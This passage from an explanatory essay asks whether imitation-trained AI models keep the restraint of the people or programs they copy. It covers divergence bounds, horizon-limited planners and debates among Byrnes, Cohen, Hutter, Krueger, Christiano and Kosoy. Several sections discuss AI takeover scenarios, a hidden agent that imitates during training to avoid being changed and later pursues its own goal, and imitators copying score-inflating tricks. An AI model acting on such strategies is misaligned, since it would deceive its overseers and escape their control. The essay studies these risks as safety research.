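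Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of learner behind the Watermaze histories, as it learns the Atari game Breakout. A transformer trains on the network's play as it goes from random to skilled over a million rounds of updates. The transformer's training then ends, and it plays by predicting the next move, as in algorithm distillation. Byrnes says it would not improve so much over the next 10 million moves that it played far better than anything it had trained on, and in quite different ways, even if its context could hold all 10 million moves.

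He would say yes for an ideal imitator, one that uses Solomonoff induction. This theoretical method of prediction treats every computer program as a hypothesis, assigns higher probability to shorter programs, and discards those that predict wrongly. One of these programs is the deep Q-network, including its rule for updating weights. With enough data, the ideal imitator would converge on that program and from then on learn whatever the network would have learned. But Solomonoff induction needs unlimited computing power.

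A transformer has a much narrower choice, because training can only select among the functions that its forward pass, a single run through its layers, can compute. Training with log-loss minimizes KL(p‖q) over the q in this set, and the minimum is zero only if the source p is in the set. Byrnes believes that a network that changes over millions of updates lies far outside the set, so even a perfectly trained transformer would copy it poorly.

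The imitator's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context, would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes to the weights. Byrnes accepts that this can work on a small scale, and cites von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on in-context learning that imitates a few steps of weight updates. But he thinks the only practical way to find out where a large learner ends up after millions of steps is to carry out those steps, which means running the learner rather than imitating it.

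One commenter made the limit more precise. Each update depends on the previous one, so a learner has to make its updates in sequence. The number of updates a transformer can make in one forward pass is therefore at most proportional to its number of layers, however long its context is. This supports Byrnes, but the limit applies to transformers and not to imitation in general. A recurrent network carries its state forward, so it can keep adding sequential steps. Another commenter reported that such a network, trained to imitate UCB over 50 pulls, kept learning up to the hundredth. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle use them in place of another network's billion weights. He doubts that training would ever find that solution, or that it would run on a reasonable amount of compute.

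Byrnes has a further reason to be skeptical of algorithm distillation, close to Marks's. He complains that researchers do not separate learning what a teacher discovered from learning how to discover things. Suppose someone watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a difficult opponent in a video game, and then beats it in two. That person has learned the opponent's weak point but nothing about how to find weak points. To tell the two kinds of learning apart, Byrnes proposes ending the training record well before the teacher has finished improving and checking whether the imitator goes on to reach the level the teacher would have reached. The main experiments of Laskin and colleagues could not provide this test, since their training histories ran until the teacher had stopped improving. A commenter offered a graph from later work as a counterexample but eventually agreed that it didn't settle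 the question, because the imitator had probably trained on more of its teacher's progress than the graph showed.

### A textbook in the context

The problem is different for language models because they can write notes for themselves. Byrnes imagines training one on text with every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He asks whether the model could answer difficult questions that the books do not answer directly, and go on to develop the subject further. His "strong prediction" is that it could not.

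Byrnes argues that the concepts depend on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A human student spends weeks on the early chapters, which changes her brain so that she can understand a sentence that used to be gibberish. A model with frozen weights has the same understanding each time it processes that sentence. It has one forward pass to get from the first definition to the idea it needs, and he thinks it has too few layers for that.

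The most detailed reply came from a reader who thinks that scaling up current methods could plausibly lead to real continual learning. The reader argued that a model generating text can work something out in its last layers, write down the result, and read it with its first layers on the next pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. The reader added that the model keeps the activations it computed for earlier text and can use them later. If it has written a good explanation of matrices, the stored activations at the end of that explanation might represent the concept well enough to serve the same purpose as updated weights.

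Byrnes answered that the notes are just more text for the model to interpret, like the textbooks. However much the model has written, at each step it has to process the textbooks and its own notes anew, in one pass. The stored activations don't remove this difficulty, because information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the words the model writes. Those words can carry little information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, each choice carries at most 17 bits, whereas the activations behind it may consist of thousands of numbers. Byrnes also believes that the notes of the mathematicians who invented linear algebra would not help the model, because a reader without the concepts couldn't use them.

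By the end of the exchange, the reader agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, and had become slightly less confident that some text could get a near-future model to pass it. But the reader still thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one failed. This would no longer be pure imitation, and the reader was not sure that learning to predict text would build such an ability at all. Byrnes's claim that no possible context could be enough is very strong, and he supports it with an intuition about depth, not a proof. The reader described a mechanism but did not show that any model uses it.

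When Byrnes wrote, nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, but two later studies come close. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes language models trained on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. Levine and colleagues put a few example Python programs in the context, gave each model 100 attempts at new programming problems, and compared the results with those of identical models trained on the modern web. The old-text models did far worse, though their scores rose slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example, such as turning a plus into a minus to reverse a cipher. This test was harder than the one Byrnes proposed, because the models were given examples but no textbook.

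For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on text filtered to remove whatever American schools teach after the fifth grade. The model describes Schrödinger's cat as a cat with two faces. Worked examples in its context helped it use what it had already learned but did not make it better at more advanced material, as Byrnes would predict. But further training with reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, brought only modest gains on the advanced problems, even when the training questions included advanced ones. Frozen weights alone therefore cannot explain the failure.

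### Restraint that comes from weakness

If either objection is correct, an imitator of a learner will be milder than the learner. Marks's shortcut sticks with the first thing that gets reward. The imitator in Byrnes's Breakout example levels off near the best play it has watched, while the deep Q-network keeps improving. Neither the shortcut nor the imitator keeps pushing the score higher, so both satisfy that part of the definition of moderation.

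The training objective, however, works against this restraint. An exact copy of the source would achieve the lowest possible log-loss, and an exact copy of a learner would keep learning for as long as the learner did. Training pushes the imitator toward that copy, and the imitator is mild only to the extent that it falls short. More varied tasks could make the shortcut useless, and a recurrent design could remove the limit on sequential steps. Engineers have good reasons to pursue both, because each would make the model more useful. Byrnes himself expects that someone will eventually build a system with real continual learning, and that it will update its weights explicitly.

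The two objections also don't apply to skills that the source has already finished learning. Byrnes accepts that a model can copy the result of learning without copying the learning, so a transformer might copy the deep Q-network's final style of play, including any trick for inflating the score that the network had found by then. In the ten-plan example, the imitator of the heavily optimized source takes the extreme plan 95% of the time without learning anything in context. Even a model that uses the shortcut follows rewards, so if flooding the workplace last brought a reward, the model will flood it again.

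## The case that an imitator keeps the restraint of whoever it imitates

Marks and Byrnes expect imitators of learners to be mild because they copy the learner badly, so better imitation would make them less mild. Cohen and Hutter, by contrast, expect that the better a model imitates people, the less likely it is to do something that no person does.

### A very bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Since training pushes the model toward being indistinguishable from people, they regard the training target as safe in itself.

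Cohen and Hutter use this argument mainly to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that an advanced imitator of people will cause extinction. That person has to explain how training an imitator to closely resemble people could make it so grossly different from them. Cohen and Hutter rebut six attempts at an explanation, including Krueger's and two by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They do not extend the argument to long-term planners and reinforcement-learning agents, which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without placing the same burdens on imitators.

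One reader accepted their conclusion but not their reasoning. This reader suggested that nobody has taken over the world because nobody could, which would make history weak evidence of what a person would do with that much power. Another reader replied that most people stop taking risks for more wealth long before they have that much power and that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would do the same. The first reader still guessed that at least a tenth of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it.

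The objection matters most when the imitator's position differs from a person's. A model that works through one keyboard at human speed has roughly a person's opportunities, so it makes little difference whether people in that position are unwilling or unable to seize power. But no person has ever run as a million copies or thought a thousand times faster than everyone else, and restraint that came from a lack of opportunity could disappear in a model that does. The second observation holds up better, because people are reluctant to let their own families die whether or not they are weak.

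### Agency borrowed from a person

Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher, defends imitation for a related reason. An AI that serves someone's values, he argues, must both represent that person in detail and care about what it represents, which is hard to arrange. A faithful imitator needs only the representation, because a model of the person already includes their values and running it means acting on them. Since the imitator's agency comes from the person it imitates, Wyeth expects that, with care, it will not remain capable in new situations while ceasing to behave well.

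The argument depends heavily on the imitation being faithful. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth suspects that imitation with massive neural networks is not safe by default, and claims only that some safe method should exist. Wyeth suggests training an imitator from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, and giving it recordings of the person's brain activity to make prediction easier.

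A critic of the plan pointed out that people keep learning for years, while a pure imitator may not. If engineers add a separate learning system to compensate, the result is no longer a pure imitator. The critic imagined a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are nice to the ghosts, then trains further for a higher score and soon stops being nice to them. Wyeth answered that the added learning should itself be imitation, so that the model learns as the person would. That would preserve the argument, but it requires imitating a learner over the long run, which Byrnes considers infeasible.

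### A bound for what the source never does

The mathematics of log-loss turns "a very bad imitation" into a number. Let A be something that the source never does, and let Q be the probability that the imitator does A at some point during a run. Write p(h) and q(h) for the probabilities that the source and the imitator produce the complete run h. Summing over the runs that the source can produce,

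KL(p‖q) = −Σ p(h) log [q(h)/p(h)] ≥ −log Σ q(h) ≥ −log(1 − Q).

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The second holds because none of these runs contains A, so the imitator gives them a total probability of at most 1 − Q. If the divergence over the whole run is ε nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), then

Q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

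This is a special case of the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state for events in general. The inequality implies that two distributions over whole runs are at least as far apart as the probabilities they give to any single event.

To find ε, we add up the divergences at each step, averaged over the source's own runs. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives this rule as a lemma. At 0.001 nats per step, ε is 0.01 for a run of ten steps, and the imitator does A with a probability of at most 1%. The limit rises to 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

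These limits cannot be improved without more information about the imitator. For example, an imitator that copies the source perfectly, except that it does A at random about once in 1,000 steps, has a divergence of almost exactly 0.001 nats per step and a 63% chance of doing A within 1,000 steps. Most real imitators probably do better than the limit, since much of their error must concern harmless matters such as which of two ordinary words comes next. But the loss is a single number and does not show how much of the error comes from doing A.

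### Familiar situations and small totals

Because the divergence is an average over the source's runs, the bound applies only if the imitator starts where the source starts and the world responds to both in the same way. The bound still covers runs in which the imitator reaches a situation that the source never meets, because the imitator can get there only by taking an action that the source would not have taken. But the bound does not apply if an operator places the imitator directly in a new situation, for example by giving it control of a million computers.

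The total divergence also has to be small, and for today's language models it isn't. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates that even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 0.593 bits per byte on its test text. The best model in the comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. The gap is about 0.045 bits, or 0.03 nats, per byte, and a byte is roughly one character of English. At that rate the limit reaches 63% after 33 characters, and over a page of text it rules out nothing.

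Even this gap is uncertain, because nobody can observe a perfect predictor. Researchers estimate its loss by extending the trend from real models, and the estimates vary. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-examines a well-known study that put the lowest possible loss at 1.69 nats per token (a word or part of one). One of the new paper's fits gives 1.89. The difference of 0.20 nats is 200 times the 0.001 nats per step in the example above.

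Foster and colleagues, however, found that when an imitator is trained with log loss over entire runs, its shortfall in reward need not grow with the length of the run. This requires that the total reward stay within a fixed range and, roughly, that the same rule govern every step, so that a longer run does not give the imitator more to learn. In their experiments, imitators of a simulated walker and an Atari player fell no further behind on longer runs. A small shortfall is less reassuring when a single action could be catastrophic, because the fixed range limits how much any one action can add to it.

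### An imitator that asks for help

That ceiling is one reason why Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, bounded the probabilities of events instead. They point out that an event whose chance rises from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than one whose chance rises from 1% to 2%. Their imitator learns as it acts, in a world that never restarts. It begins with a list of possible descriptions of the demonstrator (the source) and gives each one a weight, which it updates whenever it observes the demonstrator choose. At every step it does the following:

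1. It selects the descriptions with the highest weights. A parameter α sets how low a description's weight can be before the imitator ignores it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any selected description gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In the toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who picks types of restaurant for three fussy clients, and the imitator considers about half a million descriptions of her. After 1,000 steps of one run, the selected descriptions gave one type of restaurant probabilities between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run. Clients would have quit if they noticed that the recommendations no longer fitted their tastes, but none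 quit.

As long as the true description stays among those selected, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be. It therefore never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take, however long it runs. The chance that the true description ever drops out is at most α/w, where w is its initial weight. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, this bound is 1% over the imitator's whole lifetime. An ordinary imitator with a divergence of 0.001 nats per step reaches the same limit in ten steps.

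The guarantee is much weaker for things the demonstrator rarely does. A theorem called "Preserving Unlikeliness" bounds the probability of any event under the imitator, given its probability under the demonstrator. The bound goes to zero as the event becomes rarer, but extremely slowly. With the same α and w, two possible actions and 1,000 steps, it falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−345,000). The theorem shows that very unlikely events remain unlikely in principle, but in this example it puts no useful limit on the probability of a one-in-a-billion accident.

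The guarantees also require the list to include the demonstrator's true policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is infeasible in many settings. They need the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator to remain available, although the requests become rarer over time. Nobody has built a practical version for large models. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell call the method intractable and note that no leading language model uses anything like it.

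### When the source does it too

None of this mathematics depends on the source being human, or on A being bad. Suppose the source does A with probability P over a run. The data-processing inequality then becomes

P log(P/Q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)] ≤ ε,

which keeps Q close to P when ε is small. The table applies it to three sources, two of which have the same chances of taking the extreme plan as the cautious and optimized sources in the ten-plan example.

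| Source's chance of doing A in a run | Imitator's chance if the total divergence is 0.01 nats | Imitator's chance if it is 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 1% | at most 63% |
| 1% | at most 3% | at most 65% |
| 95% | at least 91% | at least 29% |

In the last row, the inequality guarantees that the imitator will often take the extreme plan, and the guaranteed minimum frequency rises as the imitation improves. Asking for help does not prevent this either, because the imitator would be asking the heavily optimized source. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore supports expecting restraint from models that imitate people, but not from imitators in general.

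### Models that no longer imitate only people

Few current language models only imitate people. Cohen and colleagues describe the leading models of 2024 as reinforcement-learning agents penalized for diverging from an imitator. They argue that this penalty restrains the agents only weakly, because of how a careful imitator handles new situations.

For any description of how a person behaves, another describes the same behavior until some event that has never happened, such as the first message from a new colleague, and reward-maximizing behavior from then on. Both predict the person's record equally well, so the record cannot rule out the second. If the second needs 20 bits of extra instructions, an ideal imitator that favors short descriptions still gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An imitator acting alone would almost never follow it, but an agent trained for reward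 can seek it out. The penalty for switching is at most about 14 nats, incurred once, however long the agent then continues.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, using a version with no reward training. They trained an agent to play a teacher, with a reward for cheerful replies from a student, whom Mixtral played. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent's total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats in some experiments and 20 in others. Under the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the permitted divergence, but later ones added little because Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral teacher 89% of the time.

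*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the ideal agent multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. A perfect imitator of this agent copies the altered probabilities. If developers then train the imitator for reward, with a penalty for diverging from the copied probabilities, the probabilities shift again. In the ten-plan example, one round of reward training with the stronger penalty raised the chance of the extreme plan only from 1% to about 2%. Five rounds of reward training and copying raise it to about 11%, even though each copy matches its source.

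Mixing human and machine data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose nine tenths of the record comes from people who never take the extreme plan, and one tenth comes from the heavily optimized source, which takes it 95% of the time. If the context doesn't indicate who is acting, a perfect imitator takes the plan 9.5% of the time. If the context makes it clear that the optimized source is acting, perhaps because the transcript reads like a chatbot's, the imitator takes the plan 95% of the time despite the human data.

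## The case that an imitator can lose the limits of the planner it copies

An imitator can match its source on every recorded action and still behave differently in situations the record doesn't cover. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues that this is especially worrying when the source plans ahead. A flexible model that predicts people's decisions well should come close to the process that produces them, which includes planning, but Krueger doesn't expect training to reproduce that process exactly. A person may look only a limited distance ahead, or stop caring about further gains beyond some point, and the model may learn a planner without that limit. A planner that looks further ahead has more reason to gather money or influence first, because it counts more of the later benefits.

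Such a model is a mesa-optimizer, because it searches over plans whenever someone uses it, and this search can have a different aim from training. An exact copy of a planner is also a mesa-optimizer, but it keeps the planner's limits, so being a mesa-optimizer is not enough to make a model dangerous. Krueger worries that an imitator might plan better than people do, because planning without human limits is probably simpler to describe than planning with them.

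### Three steps or ten

Suppose a planner faces the same choice at the start of every task. It can take 4 points, which ends the task, or wait and collect 1 point at each step until the task ends. The planner looks only 3 steps ahead, so it expects no more than 3 points from waiting and takes the 4.

Every task in the training record lasts 3 steps. On these tasks, a planner with no limit on its horizon also counts 3 points for waiting and takes the 4 points instead. Both planners therefore have the same log-loss on this record, and adding more 3-step tasks would not distinguish them. In a 10-step task, the bounded planner still counts 3 points for waiting and takes the 4, while the unbounded planner counts 10 and waits.

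An imitator that has learned the unbounded planner therefore scores 10 where its source would have scored 4. This may be harmless in a game. Elsewhere, a short horizon can help keep a planner moderate, because slow projects such as building up influence don't produce benefits within it.

A cap on how many points the planner values can disappear in the same way. Suppose the planner values only the first 5 points, and no training task offers more than 5. Someone then offers a choice between a certain 5 points and a coin flip for 100 points or nothing. The planner values the coin flip at 2.5 and takes the certain 5, while a copy without the cap values it at 50 and gambles.

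An imitator that favors short descriptions can learn an unbounded planner even when it copies a bounded one. Suppose the unbounded planner's description is 10 bits shorter because it doesn't have to specify a horizon. The unbounded planner then starts with 1,024 times the weight of the bounded one. Suppose also that each description allows for a 1% chance of a slip. After any number of 3-step tasks, the relative weights are unchanged, and the imitator waits in a 10-step task with a probability of about 99%.

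A few longer tasks in the record would correct this. Each 10-step task in which the source takes the 4 multiplies the odds in favor of the bounded planner by 99. After two such tasks the bounded planner is almost ten times as likely as the unbounded one, and after three it is more than 900 times as likely. A preference for simplicity decides the outcome only when the record contains little or no evidence that distinguishes the two planners.

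Real tasks can also fail to show how far ahead a planner looks. In *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2024), planners imitated an expert by pursuing the goals in its demonstration. When the demonstration had only one goal, planners that looked far ahead performed the same as shortsighted ones. But with more than one goal, in one of the paper's simulated robot environments, performance fell quickly toward the shortsighted level when the planner looked fewer than 16 steps ahead.

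### The cost of looking further ahead

The unbounded planner in the example needs little computation because it only compares 4 with the number of steps left. Planning usually takes more. With two possible actions at each step, a planner that checks every sequence must consider 8 sequences for 3 steps, 1,024 for 10 steps and about a billion for 30. A network that makes each choice in a single pass through its layers can't do this for long horizons, even if unlimited planning has a short description. Limited computation might therefore keep an imitator's horizon short, but only until engineers give the model more time to compute.

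*Universal Planning Networks* (2018) describes a network with planning built in, trained to imitate an expert. After training, the network could reach goals that required a longer horizon than it had used in training, provided that it replanned at every step. Replanning does not remove the limit on the horizon, though. A planner that looks 3 steps ahead and replans after every step can travel a long way, but in the 10-step task it still takes the 4 points at the first step, because it never counts more than 3 points for waiting.

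### What a record of human behavior rules out

Cohen and Hutter give a more extreme version of Krueger's argument. In their version, the imitator finds that certain recorded actions are simpler to describe as optimal pursuit of some goal than as human pursuit of it. In similar situations, the imitator then pursues the goal optimally, which typically means taking control of humanity to ensure success.

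They answer that training fits a model to the whole dataset. A model that predicted human planning in most situations and optimal planning in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome", because it would have to specify when to switch. They add that nobody has ever acted optimally in the sense the argument needs. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is being very thorough, but isn't seizing the world's resources to get it right. They say the argument relies on two conceptions of competence at once, ordinary good work and total control, and that only the first resembles the data.

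This is a convincing reply to the extreme version. People often act shortsightedly when a longer plan would work better, and a large collection of human behavior contains many examples of this, which have the same effect as the 10-step tasks above.

Krueger's original example is more modest, and the reply is weaker against it. An imitator can have a somewhat longer horizon than its source without planning to control the world, and the two may differ only in situations that the record leaves out. Cohen and Hutter consider a dataset in which every action is optimal, but they doubt that anyone could build one, since people generally can't recognize which actions are optimal. Their doubt is reasonable for human behavior, but engineers produce such datasets from machines quite easily. For example, the fully trained experts in Dark Room walked straight to the goal in every episode. If the imitator's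 source is a program in a narrow environment, the record may contain no evidence of the program's limits.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss models that learn a wrong explanation very close to the right one. They expect an advanced training algorithm to make the small correction. It will if the correction lowers the loss, but adding "count at most 3 steps" to the unbounded planner changes nothing in 3-step tasks, so training on them doesn't select for it.

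In an online discussion, Krueger called a similar objection a very good argument, but was unsure how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network that learns through a series of insights and adds exceptions afterward. The network might discover planning first and only later learn that people plan only a short way ahead, with rules of thumb and restrictions. Until then, it would plan without those limits. This matters little if nobody uses the model before training ends. But restrictions that affect only a few recorded actions would probably be the last ones the network learns, and it might never learn some of them.

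Krueger's post also lists reasons why the problem may be small. Mistakes in copying a person may be fairly harmless, and designers could choose models that cannot plan. He says he is very uncertain how much the issue matters.

### Predicting a person and being one

A larger and more varied record would help with Krueger's problem, but Yudkowsky (2023) gives a reason to expect inhuman thinking even from a model trained on everything people have put online. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting what a person will write is harder than being that person and writing it.

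One of his examples is a list in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. A person writes a line by picking the primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting the line reads the product first and has to find the primes. If the writer picks two of the 143 three-digit primes at random, a model that can't use the product has a log-loss of ln 143 ≈ 5.0 on the first prime. A model that can factor the product only has to guess which of the two comes first, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.7, so log-loss rewards an ability that the writer didn't need.

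Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. A person makes an error without trying, but a model needs detailed information about the person to predict which error comes next. He compares the model to an actress who guesses which mistakes her character would make. Her correct guesses don't mean she is as prone to error as the character.

Yudkowsky is right that the training objective doesn't stop at human ability, but a model that imitates people more accurately still reproduces their mistakes. One commenter imagined a very advanced language model trained on every chess game between humans and none played by computers. It might understand chess brilliantly, but it would use that understanding to predict what a human champion would play, and a modern chess program would easily beat it. There are ways to get such a model to play better than its sources, but better prediction alone is not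 enough.

The extra ability threatens moderation only if some part of the model uses it for another purpose. Cohen and Hutter cite Yudkowsky's further remark that a model able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must itself be able to reason from ends to means. They consider an extension of this argument, in which the part of the model that reasons this way discovers that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over people, and then gains it.

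Their first objection is that human means-end reasoning is fairly good but a bit lazy. Predicting people requires that kind of reasoning, and anyone who thinks it requires unlimited reasoning has to explain why.

Their second objection is that computing a plan does not carry it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects, and outputs a plan. Suppose a model predicts someone who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. The subroutine may work out which keys that person would press, but this only puts values into the memory of the computer running the model. It does not send an email or spend any money. For the subroutine to act for itself, it would have to plan with the memory values as its available actions, and predicting a person does not require such a plan.

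This answers the fear that a hidden planner will take over the model, but it is less helpful against Krueger's argument. When people use an imitator as an agent, another program carries out the actions the imitator predicts. If the imitator has learned a planner with too long a horizon, that program will carry out the planner's faulty choices. The planner doesn't need to escape or have a goal of its own, because its output is what the user asked for.

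### Two reasons for a model to search

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that, in the limit, better prediction produces an extremely capable model. But he thought the loss function left an important question open. The model might search for good plans because it is predicting a person who does so, or it might use its own search to work out what the person will write. He drew this distinction in the discussion of his post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022).

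Whether the model shares the person's limits depends on why it searches. If it searches because the person does, an accurate copy will share the person's horizon, and Krueger's errors are then the main danger. If it searches in order to predict the person, it performs a search that the person never did. The model must take the person's horizon, laziness and scruples into account in its predictions, but they don't restrict the search itself.

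Christiano later proposed a test of which kind of search gives a model most of its useful ability. The model predicts how a news story will turn out, and separately predicts a person who thinks step by step about the same question. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. In 2023, Christiano thought that each method was better in some ways, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable tasks. In the earlier discussion, he had already judged that existing models mostly optimized by imitating people who optimize.

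He also objected to inferring much about a program's ability from the difficulty of its training task. Suppose two people play rock paper scissors, and one sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. A program that wins a third of its games has not broken the encryption, however hard the task is in principle.

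Jan Kulveit, replying to the same post, made the related point that a model has limited resources and so will not use them to predict random slips. Systematic errors are worth predicting, and often the simplest way to predict them is to reproduce the process that causes them. This gives some reason to hope that an imitator will keep human limits. If a person always ignores consequences more than a year away, a model can predict that person with less computation by ignoring them too.

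But Christiano also thinks that a model is more likely to learn the process behind its data than a general habit of niceness, even if people produced all the data by trying to be nice. A commenter who agreed with most of his post was unsure about this and wanted to know more about the model and its training. If Christiano is right, an imitator will keep whatever limits are part of the process, but it may not be kind or cautious in situations where the process would have produced different behavior.

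### Kosoy's argument for a hidden agent

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, replied to Christiano that searching in order to predict may come to be favored as models grow. She assumes that an imitator has limited computing power and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Her argument has four steps:

1. A large enough network could represent a human brain directly. But a brain takes a very long description, so this hypothesis starts with little weight.
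2. Brains are not random. A predictor that understood the wider world, including how brains evolved, could infer some of their features instead of listing them.
3. A plain model of the whole world would be too expensive to compute, and it would also need a complicated rule for locating the brain's data within that world.
4. Kosoy's mathematical theories of rational agents suggest that reasoning this sophisticated can't be fully separated from the pursuit of goals. The favored hypotheses are therefore agents, which produce good predictions for reasons of their own.

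Even a very large advantage from a shorter description can be temporary. If an agent's description is 30 bits shorter than that of a direct model of the brain, the agent starts with about a billion times the brain model's weight. If the brain model predicts better by 0.001 nats per action, it would make up for this after about 21,000 actions. But if the agent predicts people's actions as well as the brain model does throughout training, the record of those actions can't reduce the agent's advantage.

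Another commenter replied that computing time may matter more than description length. The usual procedure for training a network is simple to describe but takes a lot of computation, so a network cannot run it during a single prediction. Kosoy answered that emulating a brain already takes a lot of computation, and an agent would add little to it. Only an extreme penalty on computing time would exclude the agent, and such a penalty might harm the model in other ways.

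Cohen and Hutter address an older, related argument by Christiano, though not Kosoy's. In Christiano's argument, a predictor gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings broadcast its data and will later insert well-timed mistakes to gain influence. The beings choose what to broadcast by sampling from a range of worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis without the beings, in which the data come directly from the same range of worlds, is simpler.

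Their reply shows that including an agent doesn't automatically shorten a description, because the description must also specify the agent. It doesn't answer all of Kosoy's case, because she argues that the alternatives without an agent need too much computation as well as too long a description. The fourth step is the weakest. It relies on a theory of agents that may not apply to neural networks, and Kosoy could not say what a model would have to achieve before the change occurred. She found it very believable that the language models of the time had not reached that point.

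Cohen and Hutter raise a further objection to the idea of hidden agents, in response to an argument by Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Suppose an agent inside a model imitates people during training only to avoid being changed, and plans to pursue its own goal later. Another part of the model must compute what a person would do, since the predictions have to be accurate. During training, the agent's only job is to approve that part's answers, and "a rock could do that". Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to put the agent's share of the network to better use. They admit that this argument isn't decisive, particularly when the agent and the imitating part share weights.

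Krueger's unbounded planner would survive this kind of pruning because, unlike an idle supervisor, it works out the correct prediction in every 3-step task. It needs no hidden goal or understanding of its own training. This way of losing a source's limits requires fewer assumptions than the others, although the resulting planner might be only slightly less restrained than the source.

### Telling the two planners apart

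To find out whether an imitator has learned the limits of the planner it copies, an experimenter needs tasks on which a planner with those limits and one without them would act differently. The easiest planner to copy for this test is a program with a known planning horizon. The experimenter would train the imitator only on short tasks, then run both the program and the imitator on longer ones.

In the example, the experimenter can vary the points on offer and the length of the task. Each planner waits when waiting seems worth more than the offer, so the highest offer it refuses shows how far ahead it looks.

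| Length of the task | Value of waiting to the source | Value of waiting to an unbounded copy | Choices when the offer is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 | 3 | Both take it |
| 5 steps | 3 | 5 | The source takes it; the copy waits |
| 10 steps | 3 | 10 | The source takes it; the copy waits |
| 20 steps | 3 | 20 | The source takes it; the copy waits |

If the imitator's valuation stays at 3 in longer tasks, it has kept the source's horizon, but if the valuation keeps rising with task length, it has lost that horizon. If the valuation rises to 8, for example, and then stops, that would suggest the network has a limit of its own, perhaps because it can't compute any further ahead.

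An imitator that doesn't plan could pass this test by learning to take any offer above 3 points. To detect this, the experimenter can double the reward for waiting to 2 points per step. A planner that looks 3 steps ahead will then refuse offers below 6, while an imitator that memorized the rule will still accept an offer of 4.

The test is harder to run on language models. Nobody knows exactly how far ahead the people who wrote the training text were looking, and few current models are trained only to imitate people, without reward training. If a model has a longer horizon than people do, the experimenter would have to repeat the test on a version trained only to predict text, because reward training could have lengthened the horizon.

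## What a perfect imitator inherits from its source, and how it can do better

Krueger worries about a model that fits its training record but goes wrong outside it. An imitator with unlimited data and computing power would make no prediction errors in any situation the record covers. It could still behave differently from its source, because a source often acts on information its imitator never receives.

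### An average over possible tasks

Suppose the training histories come from many tasks, and task M turns up with frequency ρ(M). Let x be the record up to the present moment. Log-loss is lowest when the imitator gives each action a the probability P(a | x), which is how often the source takes a after the record x, counted over all the tasks together. Ma and colleagues split this frequency by task:

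P(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) P(a | x, M).

The sum runs over the tasks. By Bayes' rule, the weight P(M | x) is proportional to ρ(M) P(x | M), so a task counts for more if it was common in training and if the source often produces the record x in it. The perfect imitator therefore averages the source's behavior over the tasks that are still possible. It doesn't have to list the tasks or compute the weights, because any network that reaches the lowest loss produces the same probabilities.

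Ma and colleagues conclude that algorithm distillation amounts to posterior sampling, which means drawing one task at random according to these weights (the "posterior") and acting as if it were the true one. For a single action, this gives the same probabilities as averaging.

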